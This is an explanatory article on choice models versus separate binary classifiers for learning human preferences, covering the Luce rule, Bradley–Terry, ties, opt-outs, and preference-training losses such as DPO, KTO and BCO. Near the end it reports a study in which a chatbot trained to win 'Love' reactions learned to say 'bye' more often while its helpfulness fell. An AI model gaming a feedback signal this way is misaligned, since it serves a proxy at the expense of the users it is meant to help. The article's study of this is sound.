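# Choice models and separate binary classifiers for learning human preferences

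## The data, the two kinds of model and the two independence assumptions

Choice modelling is the statistical study of how people pick one option out of several. It began in psychology, where in 1927 Louis Thurstone published a theory of how a person judges which of two things ranks higher on some scale. Economists later adapted it to forecast how people travel and what they buy, and AI developers now use the same formulas to learn which of a chatbot's answers people prefer. In all these fields, the data record which option a person picked from a small set, and researchers try to estimate from many such choices a number for how attractive each option is.

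There are two common ways to do this. A researcher can model each pick as a choice among the options on offer, or train a classifier that takes one option at a time and predicts "picked" or "not picked". The two methods look similar on paper, and they are easier to confuse because each rests on an assumption that people call "independence", although the assumptions are different.

In an early use of choice models, the economist Daniel McFadden predicted demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it opened. *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Koyejo, lists this example alongside car marketing and road pricing. McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he drew on the psychology of Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce. In AI, choice models are mainly used to build reward models, which learn from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Developers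 then use the scores to train the system or to select among its outputs. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a second use, in chatbot leaderboards, where the options are the chatbots themselves and each comparison records which of two chatbots' replies a person preferred.

### One record, two likelihoods

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper and sees three answers. Answer A explains how to blot the stain and rinse it in cold water, B suggests a dry cleaner, and C recommends bleach. The person picks A. The record consists of the prompt, the menu (the options shown, here A, B and C) and the pick. It contains no grades, so we can't tell whether the person thought A was excellent or merely the least bad, or whether B came close.

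Both methods begin by giving each answer a number, its utility, which a model computes from the prompt and the text of the answer. Call these numbers $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$. A choice model, whose unit of data is the whole menu and the single option picked from it, turns them into probabilities with the Luce rule:

$$P(\text{pick A}) = \frac{\exp(u_A)}{\exp(u_A)+\exp(u_B)+\exp(u_C)}$$

The denominator is called the normaliser. In machine learning, the function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities this way is called the softmax, so "Luce rule" and "softmax rule" name the same formula. The fraction is the likelihood of the record, meaning the probability that the model assigns to what happened.

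To train a separate binary classifier, the researcher first breaks the record into three rows: A with the label "picked", B with "not picked" and C with "not picked". The classifier passes each utility through the sigmoid, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+\exp(-u))$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The likelihood is then a product with one term per row:

$$\sigma(u_A)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(u_B)\bigr)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(u_C)\bigr)$$

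Existing software supports both formulas. For example, *TF-Ranking* (2018), a library for ranking search results, provides a per-item sigmoid loss and a softmax loss that both act on the same scores. For three items with utilities of 1, 0 and −1, the sigmoid gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, while the softmax gives about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

| Answer | Utility | exp(utility) | Luce rule | Sigmoid |
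|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.718 | 0.665 | 0.731 |
| B | 0 | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.500 |
| C | −1 | 0.368 | 0.090 | 0.269 |
| Sum | | 4.086 | 1.000 | 1.500 |

The sigmoids sum to 1.5, although the person can pick only one answer. If they were the probabilities of three independent events, the person would pick no answer about 10% of the time, exactly one about 40% of the time, and two or three about 50% of the time. Given a single pick, the probability that it is A is 0.267/0.402, or 0.665, which is the Luce probability again. The match is exact because the odds $\sigma(u)/(1-\sigma(u))$ equal $\exp(u)$, so the probabilities of the three single-pick outcomes are in the ratio $\exp(u_A):\exp(u_B):\exp(u_C)$. For any fixed set of utilities, then, the two likelihoods differ only in that the Luce likelihood is conditioned on the person picking exactly one option.

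The two methods may learn different utilities from the same data. Without the one-pick constraint, a classifier's outputs move towards win rates, meaning how often an option is picked when it appears, averaged over the menus it appeared in.

Another difference is that only the classifier's probabilities depend on the zero point of the utilities. Adding 2 to every utility in the example leaves the Luce probabilities unchanged, since it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, but the sigmoids become 0.953, 0.881 and 0.731. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) calls this property of the softmax loss translation invariance, and warns that the resulting scores can be arbitrarily bad as estimates of a label's value. The sigmoid has a fixed reference point because $\sigma(u) = \exp(u)/(\exp(u)+\exp(0))$, so the classifier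 in effect compares each option with an imaginary alternative whose utility is always 0.

### Luce's axiom

Why should exponentials and a normaliser describe human choice at all? Luce's answer, in 1959, began from a constraint on choice frequencies that anyone could observe. Write $P(a, M)$ for the probability that a person picks option $a$ from menu $M$. Let $S$ be a smaller menu inside $M$ that contains $a$, and let $P(S, M)$ be the probability that the pick from $M$ falls somewhere in $S$. The choice axiom is

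$$P(a, M) = P(a, S)\,P(S, M)$$

Picking $a$ from the full menu is as likely as first narrowing the menu to $S$ and then picking $a$ from $S$. The numbers above satisfy this condition. A person picks A or B from the full menu with probability 0.910, and picks A with probability 0.731 when offered only A and B. The product is 0.665, which is the probability of picking A from the full menu.

A lecture handout on conditional logit models from the University of Chicago (2023) gets from Luce's axioms to the softmax by way of a benchmark option, and a short version of the argument runs as follows. Assume, as Luce did, that neither option in any pair has a zero chance. Let $S$ contain just $a$ and $b$, write the axiom once for each of them, and divide one equation by the other. The factor $P(S, M)$ cancels:

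$$\frac{P(a,M)}{P(b,M)} = \frac{P(a,\{a,b\})}{P(b,\{a,b\})}$$

So the odds of $a$ against $b$ are the same in every menu that contains both. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Next choose any option $z$ as the benchmark and define $v(a)$ as the odds of $a$ against $z$. In a menu that holds $a$, $b$ and $z$, the odds of $a$ against $b$ are $v(a)/v(b)$, and by IIA they keep that value in menus without $z$. Probabilities within a menu are therefore proportional to $v$. They must also sum to one, which gives

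$$P(a,M) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} v(b)}$$

Setting $u = \log v$ turns this into the softmax. Choosing another benchmark would multiply every $v$ by the same constant. This would shift every utility $u$ by the same amount, which leaves the choice probabilities unchanged because the softmax is translation invariant.

In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove that the axiom and the statement about odds are equivalent. They have reservations about the condition that every option has some chance of being chosen, because it can force a model to allow choices that no sensible person would make. The softmax gives the bleach answer a probability of 9%, and no finite utility would reduce that to zero. They show that without the condition, the axiom leads to a two-stage process in which the person first discards every option that some preference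 ranks as inferior, and the softmax then applies to the rest.

### The same formula from hidden noise

McFadden instead derived the softmax from a model of how a person chooses. Each option has a total utility $U = u + \varepsilon$, where $u$ is the part the researcher can model and $\varepsilon$ is an error term for everything else. The person picks the option with the largest total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-\exp(-x))$, then the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Luce rule.

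Yellott (1977) gives a short proof in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. A Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time $Y$, such as the time until a radioactive atom decays. With $v = \exp(u)$, the total utility equals $\log(v/Y)$, so the option with the largest total is the one with the smallest $Y/v$. Each $Y/v$ is itself an exponential waiting time, with rate $v$. The chosen option is therefore the one with the shortest waiting time, and each option's probability of being chosen is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

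According to *Logit* (2009), a chapter of Kenneth Train's textbook on discrete choice, the psychologist Anthony Marley showed that Gumbel errors lead to the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974, that the formula requires Gumbel errors. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) calls the Gumbel distribution "Weibull", which can confuse readers of the older literature.

Psychologists had treated individual choice as random in itself. McFadden's interpretation was that each person chooses deterministically and the randomness represents what the analyst does not know about people and options (Nobel Prize website, 2018). Both interpretations give the same formula, so a good fit cannot show which is right. The spread of the noise also sets the unit of utility. Halving the spread has the same effect as doubling every utility. Doubling the utilities to 2, 0 and −2 raises the chance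 of choosing A from 0.665 to 0.867.

On a menu of two, dividing the top and bottom of the Luce rule by $\exp(u_A)$ leaves

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{\exp(u_A)}{\exp(u_A)+\exp(u_B)} = \sigma(u_A-u_B)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. The log-odds that one item beats another equal the difference in their utilities. In the example, A beats B with probability 0.731 and beats C with probability 0.881.

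Preferences about AI outputs are usually collected as pairs, which carry less information about the choice model than larger menus do. Yellott proved that other error distributions give the same probabilities as the Gumbel for pairs, but that only the Gumbel remains possible once the data include triples. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that Luce's axiom rules nothing out when every menu is a pair. The model still requires odds to multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. But pairs alone cannot show whether adding a third answer would change the odds between A and B.

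### Two assumptions called independence

Label independence is the assumption that, given each option's features, the picked/not-picked labels in one menu carry no information about each other. Separate binary classifiers make this assumption, which lets us write the likelihood of a three-option menu as a product of three sigmoid terms. The assumption is false when people pick exactly one option, because if A is picked, B and C cannot be. Under the Luce rule, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, the labels of A and B have a correlation of about −0.80.

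The Luce rule assumes IIA, which means that the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added to the menu or removed from it. Removing the bleach answer raises the chance of A from 0.665 to 0.731 and the chance of B from 0.245 to 0.269, but the odds between them stay at 2.72 to 1. Real choices can violate IIA, most clearly when a new option nearly duplicates an old one. A model can drop IIA and still assume one pick per menu. For example, the nested logit, a choice model that groups similar options, does not assume IIA, but its probabilities still sum to one.

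Separate classifiers do not get around IIA. The classifier outputs 0.731 for A and 0.500 for B whatever else is on the menu, so adding a third option cannot change the relation between them. The classifier fixes the probabilities themselves, whereas the Luce rule fixes only their ratio.

Two other uses of "independence" add to the confusion. McFadden's derivation takes the errors to be independent across options, and the Nobel Prize account attributes IIA to that step. (The Gumbel shape also matters, since by Yellott's result independent errors of another shape do not reproduce the axiom for triples.) The labels are still dependent even when the errors are independent, because the person compares all the totals and chooses the largest. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as resting on "an independence assumption that enables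 pointwise reward modeling". That assumption is that each image has a quality that does not depend on the image beside it. It is unrelated to label independence, but yields IIA when combined with the softmax on larger menus.

### The loss and the architecture

The word "pointwise" in that phrase is also confusing, because it can describe either of two separate decisions in designing a learned scoring system. The architecture determines whether a score is computed from one option or the whole menu. The loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, determines how training compares scores with the recorded picks. *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks* (2018) observes that researchers who build systems to rank search results have tried many losses, but that the vast majority of their methods score each document on its own. *RankFormer* (2023) applies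 "pointwise" to both decisions, so a pointwise scoring function can be used with a pointwise, pairwise or listwise loss.

Writers on reward models mostly use "pointwise" to describe the architecture. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines a pointwise reward model by its output, an independent score for each response. The standard reward model is pointwise by that definition, but it is also a choice model, because its developers train it on pairs with the Bradley–Terry likelihood, a method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as dominating current practice. *PaTaRM* (2025) explains that training uses a preferred and a rejected response together, while the trained model scores one response at a time, so ranking N candidates takes N runs.

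The code can be misleading in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences", and a programmer who opens the training script will find a sigmoid and a binary loss, just as in a separate classifier. The input to the sigmoid shows which kind of model it is. The input is the difference between two utilities if the model predicts a choice between two options, or a single utility if it predicts a yes/no label for one option.

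Separating the two decisions also shows where each independence assumption enters. Label independence enters through the loss, when a researcher interprets a sum of per-option terms as the log-likelihood of a menu. IIA requires both the softmax and an architecture that scores each option alone. If the utility of A can change with the other answers on the menu, the odds between A and B can shift even though the formula may still be a softmax. The Nobel Prize account describes a family of McFadden's later models that work this way.

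A pointwise Bradley–Terry model returns one number per answer, but its loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. A developer could add 5 to every score for the wine-stain question, leave the scores for all other questions unchanged, and the model would fit the recorded picks exactly as well. This supports the caution in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, which says that the absolute value of a Bradley–Terry reward has no intrinsic probabilistic meaning and that a use that needs calibrated confidence may require a further calibration step. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* is less cautious, and recommends pointwise models partly because their absolute scores suit thresholds and filters.

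## Establishing what the person was asked

The Bradley–Terry model does not fix the zero point of its scores because a person who chooses between two answers doesn't report whether either is good. Other questions do collect that information, and each has its own likelihood. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) lists pairwise comparisons, best-of-many choices, rankings and scaled comparisons among the ways a person can compare a robot's movements. Chatbots also collect thumbs-up, thumbs-down and emoji reactions to single answers. A dataset that marks answer A as "chosen" could have come from several of these kinds of question, so a researcher has to find out what the interface asked before choosing a likelihood.

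The table lists five common questions. Its last column reuses the wine-stain answers A, B and C, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1.

| Question | Likelihood of the response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pick exactly one of A, B, C | $\exp(u_A)/[\exp(u_A)+\exp(u_B)+\exp(u_C)]$ | Picks A: 0.665 |
| Pick one, or "none of these" | $\exp(u_A)/[1+\exp(u_A)+\exp(u_B)+\exp(u_C)]$ | Picks A: 0.534 |
| Yes or no to A, shown alone | $\sigma(u_A)$ | Says yes: 0.731 |
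| Tick all you like | $\sigma(u_A)(1-\sigma(u_B))(1-\sigma(u_C))$ | Ticks only A: 0.267 |
| A or B, with a tie allowed | $\exp(u_A)/[\exp(u_A)+\exp(u_B)+\nu\exp((u_A+u_B)/2)]$ | Picks A: 0.506 (with $\nu=1$) |

### Opting out, saying yes and ticking boxes

The usual way to model "none of these" is as one more option with its own utility. The Luce rule depends only on differences in utility, so the researcher can set this one to 0, which adds $\exp(0)=1$ to the normaliser. In the example, 19.7% of people then reject all three answers. Raising every answer's utility by 2 does not change the probabilities in a forced choice, but it lowers the share of people who opt out to 3.2%, because the opt-out provides a zero point to compare the answers with.

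If the menu has only one answer, A, and the person can still opt out, the Luce rule reduces to $\sigma(u_A)$, which is binary logistic regression. The classifier's alternative with a utility of 0, which was imaginary before, is now the real option of saying "no". A binary classifier is therefore the correct choice model when people see answers one at a time and say yes or no to each.

Separate binary classifiers can also be correct when people are asked to "tick all you like", because a tick for A no longer rules out a tick for B. But the labels may still not be independent. Some people tick nearly everything and others almost nothing, so the labels in one menu tend to be positively correlated. A researcher can account for some of this correlation by giving each person their own intercept.

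A log showing A selected and B and C blank looks the same whether the interface used radio buttons, which allow one choice, or checkboxes, which allow several. But the two designs produce different data even when the utilities are identical. People leave everything blank 19.7% of the time when they can pick at most one answer, and 9.8% of the time when they can pick any number.

### Ties

Chatbot leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena also offer voters a tie button. Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to such data in 1970. His model treats the tie as a third option whose utility is the average of the other two plus a constant, $\log\nu$. The probability of a tie is

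$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\exp((u_A+u_B)/2)}{\exp(u_A)+\exp(u_B)+\nu\exp((u_A+u_B)/2)}$$

Ties are most likely when the utilities are equal, and a larger $\nu$ makes them more common whatever the utilities are. With $\nu=1$ and utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, A wins 50.6% of the time, B wins 18.6% of the time, and they tie 30.7% of the time.

Analysts often avoid the extra parameter by deleting ties or by counting each as half a win for both sides. If Davidson's model holds, deleting ties causes no systematic error, because the remaining votes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but it discards evidence that two answers are close. Counting half-wins is worse because it does cause systematic error. In the example, it gives A 66% of the votes, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model would give a difference in utility of 0.66 instead of 1.

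### Approvals are not picks

Suppose everyone slightly prefers answer A to answer B. 85% would approve of both, 5% only of A, and 10% of neither. Approval would then be 90% for A and 85% for B, even though everyone would choose A over B.

A classifier fitted to the approvals would give A a utility of $\log(0.90/0.10)=2.20$ and B a utility of 1.73. These utilities predict approvals correctly, but under the Luce rule they imply that A wins only 61% of the picks. Approval rates can't be inferred from the picks either, since A would also take every pick if 10% of people approved of it and 5% approved of B.

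The Luce rule mispredicts picks from approvals here because it assumes that the noise for each option is independent. In this example, people differ mainly in how strict they are. Being stricter makes a person less likely to approve of either A or B, but it doesn't change which one they prefer. A developer needs data on picks to choose which of two answers to send, and data on approvals to decide whether an answer is good enough to send.

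### When the menu makes people opt out

If the opt-out has a fixed utility, adding an option always enlarges the normaliser, so the share of people who opt out has to fall. Sometimes it rises. Gerasimou (2020), in *The Decision-Conflict and Multicriteria Logit*, cites a study of doctors who were willing to prescribe the only drug available, but prescribed nothing when they had to choose between two. The decision-conflict logit that Gerasimou proposes allows for this by making the appeal of opting out depend on the menu:

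$$P(a,M) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} v(b) + D(M)}$$

Here $v=\exp(u)$, as before, and $D(M)$ represents how hard it is to choose from menu $M$. $D(M)$ is zero when the menu has one option and positive when it has more.

Gerasimou illustrates the model with hypothetical data. Of 30 people offered $a$ and $b$, 12 choose $a$, 3 choose $b$ and 15 opt out. With $c$ added to the menu, 8 choose $a$, 2 choose $b$, 1 chooses $c$ and 19 opt out. The odds of $a$ against $b$ stay at 4 to 1, so IIA holds among the real options. It fails for the opt-out, because the odds of $a$ against opting out fall from 0.80 to 0.42. The model reproduces these counts if $v$ is 8 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 1 for $c$, and $D$ is 10 for the pair and 19 for the full menu. If a new option is attractive enough, it can outweigh the added difficulty and reduce the opt-out share.

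Davidson's model has the same form for a pair, with $D=\nu\sqrt{v(a)v(b)}$, but the extra response has a different meaning in each model. Gerasimou assumes that people would accept any option if it were the only one, so opting out reflects indecision and never dislike. This is a strong assumption for chatbot answers, which people may reject outright. Gerasimou notes that the model can be used without it, but $D$ then combines indecision and dislike. Separate buttons for "both are bad" and "I can't decide" would record the two separately.

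### Training on thumbs: KTO and BCO

Developers can use these likelihoods to train a language model directly, with no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this with pairs. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it computes

$$r(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer under the model in training and $p_0$ is its probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. DPO uses $\beta r$ as the utility, with $\beta$ a positive constant, and fits the Bradley–Terry model. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta r(x,y_w)-\beta r(x,y_l))$.

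In the theory behind DPO, $\beta r$ for a fully trained model equals the true utility minus a constant that depends on the prompt. This constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. It doesn't cancel when a person gives a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, so the method needs a reference point, a value of $r$ at which an answer counts as neither good nor bad.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea of a reference point from prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky describe how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some baseline. The loss for one answer in Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is

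$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))] & \text{thumbs-up}\\ \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))] & \text{thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer compensate for having many more labels of one kind. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the answers that the model in training would itself give, so KTO compares each answer with a typical one. Because generating those answers during training would be slow, KTO estimates the average by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, averaging $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative result with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. When they removed $z_0$, scores fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

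KTO resembles logistic regression, but its loss is not a log-likelihood. Logistic regression uses $-\log\sigma$, which keeps growing as a prediction gets worse. The KTO loss levels off, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down that strongly contradicts the model's prediction has almost no influence on training. This helps if the label was a mistake and hurts if it was a hard but accurate example. Replacing the KTO loss with $-\log\sigma$ lowered scores by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BIG-Bench Hard. These results come from one model and one dataset, and the researchers created the labels artificially by splitting preference pairs.

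Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, stayed closer to an ordinary classifier. Their method, BCO, minimises

$$L_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{up}}\bigl[\log\sigma(\beta r-\delta)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{down}}\bigl[w(x)\log\sigma(\delta-\beta r)\bigr]$$

where the averages run over thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers. The reference point $\delta$ lies halfway between the mean of $\beta r$ for thumbs-up answers and the mean for thumbs-down answers.

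The justification for BCO is a proof that, for a preference pair, the classifier loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so reducing the classifier loss also limits the DPO loss. The gap between them is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to exactly one thumbs-up in the pair, which follows from the link between sigmoids and the Luce rule. If the preferred answer has a utility of 3 and the rejected one a utility of 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier loss is 1.36. Subtracting $\delta=2$ from both utilities reduces the classifier loss to 0.63 and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The proof makes BCO a reasonable substitute for DPO but not an equivalent, because an upper bound does not guarantee that the two losses have the same minimum.

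The weight $w(x)$ is meant to handle differences between the prompts that get thumbs-up and those that get thumbs-down, a problem that paired data do not have. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, its thumbs-up will come mostly from essays and its thumbs-down mostly from code, so the two averages in the loss will cover different mixes of prompts. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the response will get a thumbs-up, and weight each thumbs-down by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up. They tested this on simulated feedback, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. A model with 1.6 billion parameters beat GPT-3.5 Turbo in 12.2% of comparisons after training with the plain classifier loss, 13.8% with only $\delta$ added, 14.8% with only the weights added and 16.2% with both.

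Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* that standard BCO estimates its reference point, $\delta$, from all the rewards in a batch together, so the estimate shifts towards the rewards of whichever label is more common. If thumbs-up answers average 2 and thumbs-down answers average −2, the midpoint is 0, but the average over one thumbs-up and nine thumbs-down answers is −1.6. Ma, Zhao and colleagues instead keep a separate running average for each label and use the midpoint of the two.

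*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that KTO becomes a close relative of logistic regression when the model in training is itself a yes/no classifier and the reference always predicts 50%. *Step-KTO* (2025) uses yes/no labels on the steps of a mathematical argument as well as on its final answer, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO with feedback on individual functions in a program. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) altered the losses of DPO, KTO and a reinforcement-learning method to mimic how people misperceive probabilities. With these losses, models trained on a fixed dataset matched models trained on freshly generated answers, and training ran up to six times faster.

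### Options that nobody saw

KTO and BCO need both thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels. Many logs contain only clicks, copies or positive reactions, so anyone using them has to decide what the absence of a click means, since the person may never have seen the option.

Suppose the interface puts A at the bottom of the page and only 40% of people scroll that far. Everyone else chooses between B and C. With the utilities used above, A then gets 27% of the clicks and B gets 54%. A researcher who fits the Luce rule to the full menu would estimate B's utility as 0.70 above A's, when it is actually 1 below. A separate classifier leads to the same mistake because it counts every unseen A as "not picked". If the interface records what was on the screen, the researcher can sum the choice model's normaliser over the options each person saw, and drop the rows for unseen options from the classifier's data.

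People may not read every option on the screen. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gaze and mouse movements of 59 crowdworkers as they asked chatbots questions. On average, the workers paid most attention to the early part of each answer, and some barely read the answers. When two answers appeared side by side, people read the left one faster. Models that used only the text correctly predicted which answer a worker preferred about 55% of the time, and adding gaze and mouse data raised this to 64%.

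A person may read and like an answer but take no action. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model whether a person copies an answer as the product of two yes/no variables: whether they like it and whether they are inclined to act. If 80% of people like a conversational reply but only 10% of those copy it, the copy rate is 8%. If 40% like a factual answer and half of those copy it, the rate is 20%. A classifier that treats not copying as rejection would rank the factual answer higher, even though fewer people like it.

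Their method estimates both variables together. On UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated chatbot answers, it explained 52% of the variance in true preferences, against 15% for a classifier that treated not copying as rejection. The researchers simulated the copying, and the advantage shrank as the simulated users became more likely to act. The likelihood depends only on the product of the two probabilities, so copy data alone cannot distinguish an answer that many users like but few copy from one that few like but most of those copy. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it has already separated the two probabilities correctly.

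Ma and colleagues face a similar problem when they adapt a model to one user by treating that user's writing as positive examples and other people's writing as negative examples. Much of other people's writing is ordinary good prose that the user would also approve of. They subtract an estimate of this overlap from the negative part of the loss and keep the result from going below zero.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows, in a live product, the effect of ignoring people's inclination to act. The researchers, at Meta, trained a classifier to predict whether a chatbot's message would receive a "Love" reaction. People give these reactions to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, and the researchers labelled every other message 0. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the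 actual reaction rate. When the researchers trained the chatbot to score highly on the classifier, Love reactions rose by 28%. But people tend to leave these reactions at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the classifier had partly learned when people react. The share of the chatbot's messages that said "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, while a separate measure of helpfulness fell by 16%.

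## Fitting a choice model to whole menus

Once a researcher knows which options each person saw, and that the person had to pick exactly one, fitting a choice model means searching for the utilities that make the recorded picks most probable. Number the menus from 1 to $N$, and let $c_n$ be the option that someone picked from menu $M_n$. If the picks from different menus are independent, their Luce probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

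$$\ell = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl[u_{n,c_n} - \log\sum_{j\in M_n}\exp(u_{n,j})\Bigr]$$

This is the log-likelihood. Each menu contributes the utility of the picked option minus the logarithm of the normaliser. Fitting software increases $\ell$ step by step by following its gradient, which has a simple form. For one menu, the derivative with respect to the utility of option $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial u_j} = y_j - P(j,M_n)$$

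where $y_j$ is 1 for the picked option and 0 for the others. The gradient is therefore one minus the predicted probability for the picked option, and minus the predicted probability for every other option.

Suppose a person sees the three wine-stain answers and picks B, the dry cleaner. The table shows the gradient and the utilities that result from a step of size 1 along it.

| Answer | Utility | Predicted probability | Gradient | New utility |
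|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.665 | −0.665 | 0.335 |
| B (picked) | 0 | 0.245 | +0.755 | 0.755 |
| C | −1 | 0.090 | −0.090 | −1.090 |

The step raises the predicted probability of B from 0.245 to 0.551. A's utility falls the most because A had the highest predicted probability, while the bleach answer's utility hardly changes. The three gradients sum to zero, so the step changes the differences between the utilities but not their average.

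Utilities usually come from a formula with adjustable weights. If the utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as its length, the gradient for the weights is the features of the picked option minus the average features the model predicted. At the best fit, these differences sum to zero over the dataset, so the options people picked are on average exactly as long as the model predicts. A neural network uses the same gradients for the utilities and passes them back to its weights by the chain rule.

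With a weighted sum, the log-likelihood has no local peaks that could trap the search. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, count this among the reasons for the model's popularity. With a neural network, the log-likelihood may have such peaks. Software packages for R and Python include Apollo, mlogit, Biogeme, PyLogit and torch-choice (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*).

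### What cancels within a menu

If 50 of 100 people pick A, 30 pick B and 20 pick C, the best-fitting utilities are 0.92, 0.41 and 0. Adding the same number to every utility leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so utilities of 10.92, 10.41 and 10 fit equally well, and researchers fix the zero point by convention. According to Fang and colleagues, they commonly either set one option's utility to 0 or make all the utilities sum to 0.

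For the same reason, anything that shifts the utility of every option equally cancels. Let $u_{n,j} = s_{n,j} + m_n$, where $m_n$ is the difficulty of the prompt or the mood of the person. A hard question may make all three answers worse, and a grumpy person may dislike all of them, but neither affects the prediction of which one the person picks. The researcher therefore doesn't need to measure $m_n$, but would have to account for it in a regression on absolute scores. However, picks contain no information about $m_n$, and the cancellation fails if the menu includes "none of these" with a fixed utility.

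Mood can still matter if it affects some options more than others. If tired people prefer short answers, tiredness changes the difference in utility between short and long answers. A researcher can estimate this effect by including tiredness multiplied by length as a feature, but including tiredness alone would achieve nothing.

In *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026) use this cancellation to study how people word their sentences. They took sentences from recorded conversations, split each one after its main verb, and had a language model write other endings. The speaker's own ending and the alternatives form a menu. In their model, the utility of an ending is its effectiveness at conveying the message minus the effort of producing it. If every ending on the menu conveys the same message, effectiveness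 cancels and only effort remains. In 53% of these menus, against 17% expected by chance, the speaker's own ending had the lowest surprisal, meaning it was the most predictable according to a language model.

Utting and colleagues built menus of endings with different messages and treated effectiveness as constant there too, although for those menus this is only an assumption. If some endings serve the speaker's purpose better than others, the difference stays in the utilities and can distort the estimated effect of cost.

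### How options become comparable

Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons among answers about wine stains and many among pasta recipes, but none between the two groups. If each option's utility can vary independently, each group has its own zero point. A researcher can then compare the utilities of two options only if a chain of comparisons links them.

Even a linked set may have no finite best fit. If A wins every comparison it appears in, raising its utility always improves the fit, so the estimate grows without limit. Fang and colleagues cite a condition that Ford proved in 1957 for paired data. Finite, unique estimates exist only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group has beaten an option in the other. A penalty on large utilities avoids the problem. It also gives a value for the gap between the stain answers and the recipes, but the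 penalty alone determines that value.

Errors accumulate along a chain of comparisons. After 100 comparisons of two equally attractive options, the standard error of their difference in utility is about 0.2. If ten such links form a chain, the standard error for the two options at its ends is about 0.63. Negahban and colleagues relate accuracy to the pattern of links, which can help a survey designer decide which options to compare.

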